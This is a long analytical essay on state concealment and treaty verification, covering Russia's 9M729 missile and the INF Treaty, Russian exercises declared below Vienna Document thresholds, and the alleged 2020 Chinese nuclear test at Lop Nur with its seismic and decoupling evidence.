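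On 18 August the United States fired a cruise missile from a ground launcher on San Nicolas Island, off California, and announced that the missile had flown more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon confirmed that it had used an Mk-41 launcher but said the system differed from the one in Romania. The United States could test so soon because it had begun research on new ground-launched missiles in late 2017. The treaty banned production and flight tests but not research, much as the 1958 moratorium had left both sides free to prepare for new tests.

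Trump gave Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty as his reasons for leaving. China had built up a large force of intermediate-range missiles. Russia had made a similar complaint in 2007, when its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year the two governments jointly proposed opening the treaty to other countries, but none joined. *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (Chekov, 2024), a Russian study, also lists the restriction to two parties among the treaty's controversial features.

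The violation alone does not explain why the treaty ended when it did. The United States had known about it for at least seven years, and in December 2017 the Trump administration still said it valued the treaty. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, had said the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage. The Diplomat called John Bolton, who had become national security adviser in 2018, the simplest explanation for the withdrawal.

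Later American missile deployments also suggest that China mattered. The US Army took its new ground-launched system, the Typhon, to the Philippines in 2024 and to Australia in 2025. But Washington also agreed to station such missiles in Germany, so China was not the only intended target.

Without the 9M729, however, the United States would have found it much harder to leave the treaty. European governments wanted to keep it, and NATO could hardly have declared that Russia bore "sole responsibility" for its end if the United States had cited only China. The violation made the withdrawal easier to justify and probably brought it forward. It probably would not have ended the treaty by itself, since two administrations had tolerated it for years.

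### A moratorium on missiles Russia said it did not have

*Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) says that, in place of the treaty, President Putin promised not to deploy the previously banned missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. Reuters (2019) reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov invited the United States and other NATO countries to do the same on the day the treaty ended.

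They refused because Russia had already deployed the 9M729, reportedly in four battalions. Russia saw no contradiction because, by its account, the missile's range was below the banned ranges. While the moratorium was in force, Ryabkov repeated that Russia "did not have and does not have" missiles of those ranges (TASS's *Russia views moratorium on short-and medium-range missiles as priority*). On this reading, the moratorium applied only to future weapons and would have left the 9M729 in place.

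Putin tried to meet the objection in October 2020 by offering inspections to show there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In return, he wanted to inspect the American launchers in Romania and Poland. In early 2022 the United States said it was willing to discuss limits on deployment, but it broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine.

Russia's foreign ministry ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025, saying the conditions for it had disappeared. It cited deployments of the Typhon launcher to the Philippines and Australia. The Typhon uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks. This shows that Russia was right that the hardware could be adapted, though it does not prove that the launchers in Romania could ever fire Tomahawks.

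### The missile in Ukraine

Less than three weeks later, Russia began repeatedly firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, according to Ukrainian officials. One of them told Reuters that Russia had launched the missile 23 times between 21 August and late October, and twice in 2022 (*Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty*, 2025). A military source said that a missile fired on 5 October had flown over 1,200 kilometres.

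That distance comes from a government at war with Russia, but the wreckage provides a partial check. Reuters examined photographs of two fragments marked 9M729 from Lapaiivka, a village in western Ukraine. The village is more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory, so a missile fired from Russia must have flown farther than both the old treaty limit and the range Matveyevsky had claimed. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile specialist, found the engine and other parts consistent with a 9M729. In February 2026 the Greek news site insider.gr, in *Χρήση του πυραύλου Cruise 9M729 από Μόσχα στην Ουκρανία*, reported on another Reuters investigation, with images of debris from four parts of western Ukraine. Analysts at the defence publisher Janes thought the debris was highly likely to have come from the missile. A Ukrainian security agency reported at least four more launches on 17 February.

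Russia was free to extend the missile's range after August 2019, so these flights cannot prove what Russia tested before 2015. But they make it much harder to believe that the design could fly only 480 kilometres, especially as Russia had described the missile as a minor modification of an older weapon.

### What a denied missile could signal

At first the programme was probably not meant to signal anything. Coats judged that Russia wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while it "quietly built and deployed" the missiles, which would work best if nobody noticed. Russia could also legally show that its cruise missiles could reach distant targets, as it did in October 2015, when its ships in the Caspian Sea fired naval cruise missiles more than 1,500 kilometres at targets in Syria.

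From May 2013, however, Russia knew that Washington had noticed the missile. Gottemoeller argued in late 2015 that exposure was restraining Russia, which had not yet deployed the missile. Russia deployed it a year later. Whether or not Russia intended the deployment as a signal, NATO officials with access to intelligence could infer from it that Russia wanted the weapon enough to endanger the treaty. In March 2017 General Paul Selva, a senior American officer, told Congress that Russia had deployed the missile to threaten NATO facilities.

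Denial still limited Russia's political use of the missile, because it could not openly threaten Berlin with a weapon that it said could fly only 480 kilometres. In 2014 Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of the Russian general staff, had said that missiles of the banned ranges could "cool the heads" of leaders in Poland, Romania and the Baltic states. By the time Russia ended its moratorium in 2025, it was making the threat in public. Ryabkov used almost the same words as Baluyevsky, saying that Russia had to "cool down overheated heads in some NATO capitals", according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The Russian Foreign Ministry explains why Russia lifted the moratorium*.

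Some Western analysts saw the 9M729 strikes on Ukraine as part of the same pressure on Europe. Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies thought Russia would benefit from testing the missile in battle, but that 23 launches implied a military purpose. Russia's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about the 9M729. Russia has been much more open about the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile. It first fired the Oreshnik at Ukraine in November 2024, and Putin announced the missile's mass production in August 2025.

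## Military exercises kept below the notification limits: Zapad and the Vienna Document

The Vienna Document commits governments to openness about their military exercises, whereas the INF Treaty banned a class of weapons. It covers the 57 countries of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and all the members of NATO. A government may exercise as many troops as it likes, but it must tell the others in advance and let them watch the larger exercises. This commitment is political and not legally binding. Russia has repeatedly declared troop numbers just below the limits that trigger these obligations, while outside estimates were several times higher.

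### What the document requires

The current version, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011), requires written notice at least 42 days before an exercise involving at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 other armoured combat vehicles or 250 large artillery pieces. The host must also invite observers from all the other participating countries if the exercise involves at least 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 other armoured combat vehicles or 250 large artillery pieces.

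These limits apply to land forces training together "under a single operational command", with or without ships and aircraft. They cover Europe and Central Asia, but Russia only as far east as the Urals.

The Vienna Document has looser rules for an exercise that commanders call without warning their troops. The government does not have to give 42 days' notice, but it must still notify the other participating states when the troops start moving. It must invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

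### Three ways to stay outside the rules

A large exercise can avoid the notification limits if its organisers divide it into parts with separate commanders. Before Zapad-2021, Russia notified the other Vienna Document states that about 7,500 troops would take part, while its defence ministry announced about 200,000. According to a US statement at the OSCE, the ministry also said that no more than 6,400 of them would serve under a single operational command. The United States called this an apparent contradiction and asked Russia to explain it. On Russia's reading, there was no contradiction because the document does not require a government to add up exercises under separate commands.

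Russia can also call an exercise a surprise inspection. NATO (2017) reports that Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, counted 24 large inspections by November 2017, some of which reportedly involved about 150,000 troops. NATO complains that these inspections avoid the requirement for prior notice. The Vienna Document allows this if the troops had no warning, which outsiders can hardly check. Russia used one such inspection to mask troop movements at the start of its intervention in Ukraine in 2014.

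The simplest method is to declare a number just under the limit. Russia holds one major exercise a year, usually in a different military district each time, and NATO compared the declared figures with outside estimates:

| Exercise | Military district | Troops declared | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz 2008 | North Caucasus | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Zapad 2009 | Western | 11,900 | 13,000 |
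| Zapad 2013 | Western | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Vostok 2014 | Eastern | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Tsentr 2015 | Central | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | Southern | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | Western | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

Russia always declared fewer than 13,000 troops for exercises in the western and southern districts, where the Vienna Document applies, but was willing to declare about 100,000 in the eastern and central districts, which are mostly or wholly outside the area the document covers. A low figure does not prove deception. Russia declared only 12,000 troops for a 2011 exercise in the central district, and the outside estimate was the same. The outside estimate for the 2008 exercise is doubtful because it equals the size of the force that entered Georgia days after the exercise ended. But a Russian general, Yuri Netkachev, told a newspaper at the time that the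 official figure for that exercise was too low and that the purpose was to avoid inviting observers.

### Counting the troops in Zapad-2017

Russia and Belarus said that Zapad-2017, held from 14 to 20 September, would involve 10,200 troops in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. On these figures, the Belarusian part required notice but no observers, and the Russian part required neither. The declared 250 tanks, 430 other armoured vehicles and 200 artillery pieces were also below every limit for observers.

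Other governments expected far more troops. Poland's general staff estimated 100,000, Lithuania 140,000 and Ukraine 240,000. Igor Sutyagin, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, estimated 65,000 to 70,000 and explained his method in RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017). He began with the equipment that Russia had declared for its own territory, which roughly matched that of a tank regiment, an infantry regiment and a reconnaissance battalion. At full strength, these units have about 4,700 men in total, not the declared 2,500. With the 10,200 in Belarus, this already made 14,900.

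Russia had ordered 4,162 rail wagons to carry equipment to Belarus and back, compared with 50 the year before. Sutyagin thought this was enough for an entire tank division of about 9,600 men and several thousand others. He added some 41,000 troops from two army corps and the airborne forces, whom he expected to take part unannounced.

After the exercise, Sutyagin made a new count from the units named in Russian official statements and other open sources. RUSI's *RDS Special* gives his total as about 48,000 troops, of whom about 23,000 were in the areas officially set aside for Zapad. His forecast had been too high because he assumed that units would come at full strength. The tank and infantry regiments he found at one range had sent only about 1,100 men there between them, and the tank division sent a few battalions to Belarus, where Belarusian officials counted 3,100 Russian soldiers in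 all.

Others had also misread the wagon order. Kofman (2017) argued in *What actually happened during Zapad 2017* that Russia had probably ordered the wagons in 2016 for a larger exercise and then reduced the plan. Ants Laaneots, a former commander of the Estonian armed forces, reported in ICDS's *Zapad-2017* (2017) that Belarus said it had allowed only 400 wagons. He suspected that this limit had disrupted a Russian plan to send a much larger force, but Kofman found nothing to support such theories.

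Kofman's estimate was about 45,000, which differs from Sutyagin's mainly because Kofman left out 3,000 soldiers on Sakhalin, an island in the Pacific, whose training may have had nothing to do with Zapad. Nicholas Myers, who analyses the Russian and Belarusian armed forces, arrived at about 40,000 in The National Interest's *The Other Russian Military Exercises of Fall 2017* by including only exercises that seemed to follow the same scenario. Russia reported at least 261 exercises that September, so the total depends heavily on which ones an analyst includes. Myers thought 12,700 was probably accurate for the exercises officially named Zapad.

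The figure of 100,000 is much less well supported. NATO's Jens Stoltenberg and the German defence minister both used it before the exercise, but Giles (2018), in *Russia Hit Multiple Targets with Zapad-2017*, found no visible evidence for it. It may have come from the Russian press, which, according to Laaneots, had reported several times that up to 100,000 soldiers would take part, citing the defence ministry.

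*NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games* (Nordwall, 2017) reports that NATO was still putting the total at nearly 100,000 in late October. Russia's ambassador to NATO, Alexander Grushko, replied that NATO was counting all military activity in Russia as part of Zapad. His objection had some merit, and Giles warns that the same method would make many small, unrelated NATO exercises look like one huge one.

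Even so, Russia probably broke the rule on observers. Sutyagin counted 23,000 troops in the official areas, well above the threshold of 13,000 for observers, although his lists include ships' crews and air-defence units, which may not count towards limits on land forces. Whether the troops had a single command matters as much as the total. Kofman describes the general staff working to put the forces in a battle area 600 kilometres wide under one command. Oleg Salyukov, the commander of the Russian army, said afterwards that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise". RUSI was more cautious and called the exercise a possible violation.

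Belarus also declared a number below the limit but still invited observers and foreign journalists. Russia offered military attachés a closely managed visitors' day near St Petersburg. As ICDS points out, most of the exercise therefore took place where foreign observers could not watch it.

The low declared figure did not make Russia look weak. Giles argues that Russia's silence encouraged Western media to speculate, which made the exercise more intimidating. Kofman thought Zapad may have succeeded as a show of readiness before it began. When the exercise turned out to be smaller than the highest estimates, Russia said this proved the West had exaggerated. Under-reporting allowed Russia to avoid inspection and appear stronger than it was, though there is little evidence that it planned both effects.

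### The exercise before the invasion of Ukraine

In January 2022, when Russia already had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine, it began moving more troops into Belarus. The two governments called this the first stage of an exercise named Allied Resolve, a test of their ability to reinforce each other. In the second stage, from 10 to 20 February, the troops were to practise repelling an attack. Alexander Fomin, a Russian deputy defence minister, said the numbers would stay within the Vienna Document's limits, but Russia had nearly 30,000 troops in Belarus, according to Arms Control Today's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations*.

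On 15 February Russia's defence ministry announced that some units near Ukraine were returning to their bases. The next day Belarus's foreign minister, Vladimir Makei, said that not one Russian soldier would remain in Belarus after the exercise. But on 20 February Belarus's defence minister, Viktor Khrenin, announced that the exercise would continue because of fighting in eastern Ukraine. Russia invaded on 24 February, and troops who had come to Belarus for the exercise advanced towards Kyiv.

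Other governments could see that the official description was incomplete. Commercial satellites photographed new camps, field hospitals and a temporary bridge over the Pripyat river, close to the Ukrainian border. An invasion would need such hospitals and bridges. Ukraine used a Vienna Document procedure that gives a country 48 hours to explain unusual military activity, and Russia did not answer in time. On 18 February Michael Carpenter, the US ambassador to the OSCE, told a meeting there that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and around Ukraine, including the forces it backed in eastern Ukraine. The figure had risen sharply since the end of January, so Russia was not withdrawing.

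Observers could not tell from the build-up alone whether President Putin had decided to attack. He might have been trying to extract concessions, since in December Russia had demanded that NATO stop admitting new members. American and British officials were confident that an invasion was coming because they also had secret intelligence about Russian plans. French officials, who could see the same troops, thought an invasion would do Russia too much harm to be worthwhile. Russia could not hide 30,000 soldiers, but calling their deployment an exercise gave them an innocent reason to be within reach of Kyiv and helped sustain doubts about Russia's intentions.

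### The Vienna Document after 2022

The agreement's members are supposed to update and reissue it every five years, but they have not agreed on a new version since 2011, and had already failed twice before the invasion. One statement at the OSCE blamed the second failure mainly on Russia. The Arms Control Association reported that in August 2022 Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, said the document remained formally in force but had no prospect of being put into practice.

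Russia then withheld the data on its armed forces that members exchange every year. Arms Control Today's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023) quotes a Russian letter that blamed Ukraine for refusing to take part in that year's exchange and the Czech Republic for no longer carrying out its commitments towards Russia. Russia argued that any data it supplied would reach both countries.

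Belarus still paid attention to the limits when it planned Zapad-2025. In February 2025 Valery Revenko, a Belarusian defence official, called the exercise "large and observable" and said it would involve more than 13,000 people, according to TASS (2025). In May he announced that Belarus and Russia would almost halve the number and move the exercise away from the border. BelTA's *Belarus’ Defense Ministry to invite foreign observers to Zapad 2025* (2025) reports that he said observers were therefore no longer compulsory but that Belarus would invite them anyway. It invited every Vienna Document country, including Ukraine, according to Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025). An American diplomat attended, but Poland, Lithuania and Latvia declined, according to Pozirk's *US diplomat monitors Zapad-2025 drill in Minsk region* (2025).

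This time the Russian figure was higher than the outside estimate. According to OSW's *A moderate demonstration of power* (2025), Lithuanian intelligence expected 30,000 troops across Russia and Belarus, including 8,000 in Belarus, 2,000 of them Russian. On the last day of the exercise, Putin said that 100,000 were taking part. PISM, a Polish research institute, treats his statement as proof that both countries had deliberately declared too few. But Belarus's figure of 8,000 covered only its own territory, so it is consistent with Putin's. PISM also suggests that Putin's figure may have been manipulated. With much of his army fighting in Ukraine, he had good reason to exaggerate how many troops he could spare.

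### Ocean Venture, 1981

Concealment can also make a demonstration more impressive. In August and September 1981 the United States led a naval exercise called Ocean Venture. According to Benjamin Fischer, a CIA historian, 83 American, British, Canadian and Norwegian ships, led by the aircraft carrier *Eisenhower*, sailed undetected through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. They kept radio silence, jammed radars and sent out false radar signals. They also evaded a satellite that the Soviet Union had launched to find them.

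Soviet reconnaissance aircrews could identify the ships once they came within reach, but at first could not track them. American fighters then made mock attacks on the Soviet aircraft as they refuelled in the air. Four ships went on to the Barents Sea and spent nine days near the Kola Peninsula, home of the Soviet Northern Fleet.

The fleet had to hide to show that it could approach unnoticed, and it had to appear afterwards so that Soviet commanders would know they had missed it. If Soviet forces had tracked it all the way across the Atlantic, it would have shown them only that the United States had many ships, which they already knew.

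The Americans had not promised to announce such an exercise. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the political agreement from which the Vienna Document later developed, called for notice of major land manoeuvres but not of naval exercises. The Act did cover Zapad-81, which the Soviet Union held that same September with about 100,000 troops, according to ICDS. The Reagan administration later accused Moscow of giving inadequate notice.

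## The alleged Chinese nuclear test of June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly exploding a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site in Xinjiang. According to the United States, China muffled the explosion so that monitoring stations would barely detect it. China denies the charge, and outsiders have little evidence to judge it by except some very weak seismic signals recorded at a station in Kazakhstan.

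### The test ban and the voluntary moratoria

The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, but the CTBT forbids them too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that President Clinton signed it on 24 September 1996 with the pen Kennedy had used for the earlier treaty. The CTBT bans civilian nuclear explosions as well as military ones, so a government can no longer comply by calling a test peaceful, as India did in 1974.

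The treaty is still not in force. All 44 states on a list of countries that had nuclear weapons or the potential to make them must ratify it first. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide from the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but only 35 ratifications from the 44 listed states. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the position of the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. According to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the Berlin research institute SWP, the senators' concerns included the difficulty of verifying a ban in China and Russia.

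A signature still has some legal effect, because a general rule of treaty law forbids states to undermine the purpose of a treaty they have signed. The three largest nuclear powers have separately promised not to test. The Soviet Union began its moratorium in 1990, the United States stopped testing in 1992, and China has announced no test since 1996. The American moratorium allows the United States to resume if another state tests. SWP points out that the charges against China and Russia might therefore give Washington a legal justification for testing.

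### What counts as an explosion

When an atom of plutonium splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. An experiment is subcritical if each round of splitting is smaller than the one before, so that the reaction dies out, and supercritical if each round is larger, so that the reaction grows until the material flies apart. The United States reads the treaty as setting a zero-yield standard, which permits subcritical experiments but forbids supercritical ones, however little energy they release. It has carried out 34 subcritical experiments in Nevada since 1992. By SWP's figures, such an experiment releases fission energy equivalent to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT, far less than the largest of the secret Los Alamos experiments did in 1961.

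The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" without defining an explosion. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that the negotiating parties all understood the ban to cover every self-sustaining chain reaction. But Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist, told NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* that China and Russia may consider small chain reactions permissible as long as the blast stays small. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, call zero yield more a political distinction than a technical one.

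These views are compatible, because negotiators may have agreed on what they meant and a later government may still exploit what they did not write down. The physical boundary is clear in theory, but nobody outside the test chamber can measure whether an experiment crossed it.

### Accusation, denial and two statements from Vienna

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation on 6 February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He said the United States was "aware that China has conducted nuclear explosive tests" and that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He gave a date for only one test, 22 June 2020. American officials had voiced suspicions since 2019, when they said China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before. Liang describes the Geneva speech as the first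 direct American charge that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

DiNanno also said that China had hidden its tests because it "recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". Concealment is weak evidence that China believed this, because a government that thought very small chain reactions were lawful would still have reason to hide them, both to avoid an argument about the treaty and to keep its weapons data from rivals.

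The CTBTO, the Vienna-based organisation that is building the treaty's monitoring network, responded the same day. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the date of the alleged test. On 11 February a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext for its own tests.

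On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more detail at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, which he placed at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that Yeaw saw "very little possibility" of its being anything but a single explosion. He said that the device had produced a nuclear yield, but he would not say how large it was or whether the United States had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

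Floyd then issued a second statement saying that the network had in fact recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 Universal Time. They were far too weak for anyone to establish their cause from these data alone.

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd mentioned the two events only after 11 days, and suspects some contact between Washington and Vienna in the meantime. Floyd's statements do not contradict each other, since he first denied that anything had looked like a test and later described signals too faint to identify. But he would have attracted less suspicion if he had mentioned the events in the first statement.

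### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so it produces mainly compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the path of the wave. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, which also produces strong shear waves, in which the ground moves from side to side. Compressional waves arrive first, so seismologists can measure the two types separately. Strong compressional waves with weak shear waves suggest an explosion.

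The comparison works best with recordings from several directions, because an earthquake sends out its waves unevenly and a single station may lie where the shear waves are weak. But a small event may register only at the nearest station.

The CTBTO's network will eventually have 337 facilities, of which over 90 per cent are ready. Different facilities detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the ocean, very low-pitched sound in the air, and airborne radioactive material. Floyd told Черненко, in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, that the network can detect a nuclear explosion of 500 tons or more anywhere in the world. That limit is about one-thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and half what the network's designers had aimed for. He expects it to fall further but said that the network would never detect explosions with yields close to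 zero.

The 500-ton figure is the network's detection threshold for the whole globe, but in some places it can detect much smaller explosions. At known test sites, seismologists can compare a new signal with recordings of past explosions. Liang cites two experts from the Livermore weapons laboratory who estimated in 2020 that this might reveal explosions of a few tons or less. However, detecting an event is easier than identifying it. The network recorded the events of 22 June 2020, which were far below 500 tons, but its analysts could not say what had caused them.

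### Muffling an explosion in a cavity

When a nuclear device explodes packed tightly into rock, it crushes the surrounding rock and sends a powerful shock into the ground. Exploding the device in a large cavity, which specialists call "decoupling", turns much less of the energy into seismic waves, because the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls and presses on them less violently.

The United States tried it in 1966 in an experiment called Sterling, exploding a nuclear device in a cavity inside a salt dome in Mississippi. The cavity made the explosion look about 70 times smaller than it was. Liang, relying on a 2012 National Academies report, gives that as the greatest reduction on record. A cavity in hard rock would reduce the apparent yield less, by a factor of 20 to 40.

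Which figure applies to Lop Nur is debatable. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suitable for muffling because it lies in a salt lake. But Liang notes that China's known underground tests there were in granite and other rock, and a dried-up lake is not a deep salt dome. The lower range is therefore the safer assumption.

Estimates of how large the event of June 2020 appeared also vary. The Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR put it at 3 to 15 tons, and the State Department, according to SWP, at 10. Multiplying by the reduction factors gives the possible size of a muffled explosion:

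| Apparent yield | True yield in rock (factor 20) | True yield in rock (factor 40) | True yield in salt (factor 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tons | 60 tons | 120 tons | 210 tons |
| 10 tons | 200 tons | 400 tons | 700 tons |
| 15 tons | 300 tons | 600 tons | 1,050 tons |

The range covers quite different kinds of test. It also holds only if there was a cavity, which nobody has shown publicly.

Muffling is risky for the tester too. The National Academies thought that uncertainty about how well a given cavity would muffle a blast posed "a difficult technical challenge". A state that misjudged the cavity's effect could produce a signal that every station in the region would recognise.

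On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect muffled tests. According to NNSA (2026), the agency measured the ground motion, low-pitched sound and electromagnetic signals, and released tracer substances to sample. In October Matthew Napoli, an NNSA official, described what was apparently the same experiment. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, he said the team had prepared a very large cavity about 300 metres down and exploded a very large charge in it.

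The NNSA's announcement was itself a demonstration of capability. The agency's head, Brandon Williams, called the experiment "a clear message" and said that "you cannot evade American innovation". A state considering cheating might take that seriously, but Williams released no results showing how much the detection limit had improved.

### How far the evidence goes

NORSAR analyzed the recordings independently and found that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, which is consistent with an explosion. It added that natural earthquakes can produce a similar pattern, particularly in data from only one good station. Ben Dando, who leads its verification work, told Brumfiel that there was no "really strong conclusive evidence" and that NORSAR could neither confirm nor deny a test.

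Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. This is only weak evidence against a test, because the crew could have worked elsewhere on the large site, and a small explosion deep inside a mountain might leave the surface unchanged. Rodgers and Bermudez also searched earthquake databases and found only a natural-looking event about 200 kilometres away. Lewis had also searched public seismic data without success. Both searches missed the two small events that Floyd later reported, which suggests that public catalogues are of little use for events of this size.

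Osugi adds that nobody has reported radioactive traces. There is only one kind of evidence for a test in June 2020, whereas in 1979 the flash, the sheep thyroids and the underwater sound each pointed to an explosion in the same region.

SWP takes a firmer view than NORSAR, describing two distinguishable explosions and suggesting that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing. This is hard to accept because the positions Floyd published for the two signals are about 59 kilometres apart. NORSAR warns that the locations cannot be determined precisely, so the true ones could be closer together, but in that case the published positions do not support the collapse theory either. Osugi calculates that both positions are well over 100 kilometres from the test site. Yeaw had spoken of a single explosion.

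SWP's other main argument is that a yield of 200 to 400 tons would be too large for the chemical explosions that the treaty allows in weapons research. But that estimate assumes that someone muffled an explosion, which is much of what SWP is trying to prove. Without that assumption, the yield falls to around 10 tons, and the event could have been an ordinary chemical blast or a small earthquake.

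There are still reasons to take the charge seriously. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies China's nuclear forces, told Brumfiel that it was consistent with years of activity at Lop Nur, where satellite images show at least one new tunnel. He thought that American officials might have secret intelligence to support it. China has rejected the charge without offering another explanation for the signals. But the United States and Russia have also been building at their own test sites, and a new tunnel can be used for permitted experiments as well as forbidden ones. The public evidence makes an explosion plausible but does not prove that there was a nuclear one.

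### What China could have learned

If China did test, it had good technical reasons. It has carried out far fewer tests than the United States, and with cruder instruments. Its arsenal has grown from the low 200s of warheads in 2019 to about 600. Zhao suggested China might want smaller weapons for a limited war, or new warhead designs for hypersonic missiles.

The usefulness of a hidden test depends on its size. According to Liang's summary of the National Academies' assessment, explosions under 100 tons would help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 and 1,000 tons could help to develop better or more compact designs. An experiment barely above criticality would be useful mainly for safety and for checking some calculations. A state that hid such a test so carefully would presumably have conducted it to collect data rather than to send a signal to others.

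SWP considers 200 to 400 tons unusually high for a one-point safety test, which weakens the safety explanation. But safety tests can go wrong. Rodgers and Bermudez cite Coulomb-C, an American safety test in 1957 that unexpectedly yielded 500 tons. Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons expert, told NPR in reference to the planned tests DiNanno had mentioned that China might designate a yield of hundreds of tons for a safety test in case the weapon failed it. An accident would explain one event, but it would not easily explain the continuing programme that Washington alleges.

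### Why inspectors cannot go to Lop Nur

The treaty's negotiators knew that instruments could not detect every explosion, so they added other checks. Once the treaty is in force, a state with doubts about an event can ask for an explanation, directly or through the CTBTO. If the answer does not satisfy it, the organisation's governing body can send a team to the site to look for physical and radioactive traces. The treaty is not in force, partly because the United States has not ratified it, so the United States cannot demand an inspection of Lop Nur.

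*La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (Africanews, 2026) reports that about 250 experts gathered in Namibia in November 2026, with some 150 tons of equipment, to practise investigating an imaginary nuclear test. It was the third such exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Some participants played the inspectors and others the inspected state, and Russian experts took part. Even if the treaty entered into force tomorrow, inspectors would reach Lop Nur more than six years after the alleged test, and the shorter-lived radioactive traces would be gone.

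The treaty also provides for confidence-building measures. Osugi suggests that China might have prevented the dispute by giving notice of any chemical explosion above 300 tons, but an event of about 10 tons would have fallen below that threshold. Visits might have done more, but when the Biden administration invited the other four recognised nuclear powers to send observers to the Nevada site, China and Russia declined. Rodgers and Bermudez would like the five to agree on a definition of a nuclear test and exchange visits. If that fails, they would accept openly monitored tests below about 500 tons, which would legalise tests of the size that DiNanno accuses China of preparing.

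### The American order to test

On 30 October 2025, more than three months before the Geneva speech, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He posted the order shortly before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. According to reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ έδωσε εντολή για δοκιμές πυρηνικών όπλων*, Russia had announced a successful test of a nuclear-powered torpedo the day before, and one of a nuclear-powered cruise missile three days before that. Neither test involved a nuclear explosion.

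It was unclear what Trump had ordered. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions and others missile flights, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it already does so in many ways without exploding them. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, soon played down the announcement.

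The following March, DiNanno told a Senate committee that the government had still not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He said that officials had not discussed atmospheric tests, but he did not rule out underground explosions. He also argued that Russian and Chinese testing put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it did not test. Other experts think that China, with its short test record, would gain more than the United States from a general return to testing.

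### Late disclosure or pretext

The Geneva accusation came one day after the expiration of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. Hansler and Atwood report in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* that DiNanno proclaimed "the end of US unilateral restraint" in the same speech and called for a new agreement that would include China.

American officials present the accusation as disclosing a violation they had followed for years. The record partly supports them, since the State Department raised concerns about Lop Nur in 2019, before the alleged test. A former senior official told CNN that the government had declassified the information about the alleged test. Rodgers and Bermudez offer a technical reason for the firmer tone of 2026. The NNSA ran experiments on hidden explosions between 2021 and 2023, which may have allowed analysts to reinterpret the old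 signals.

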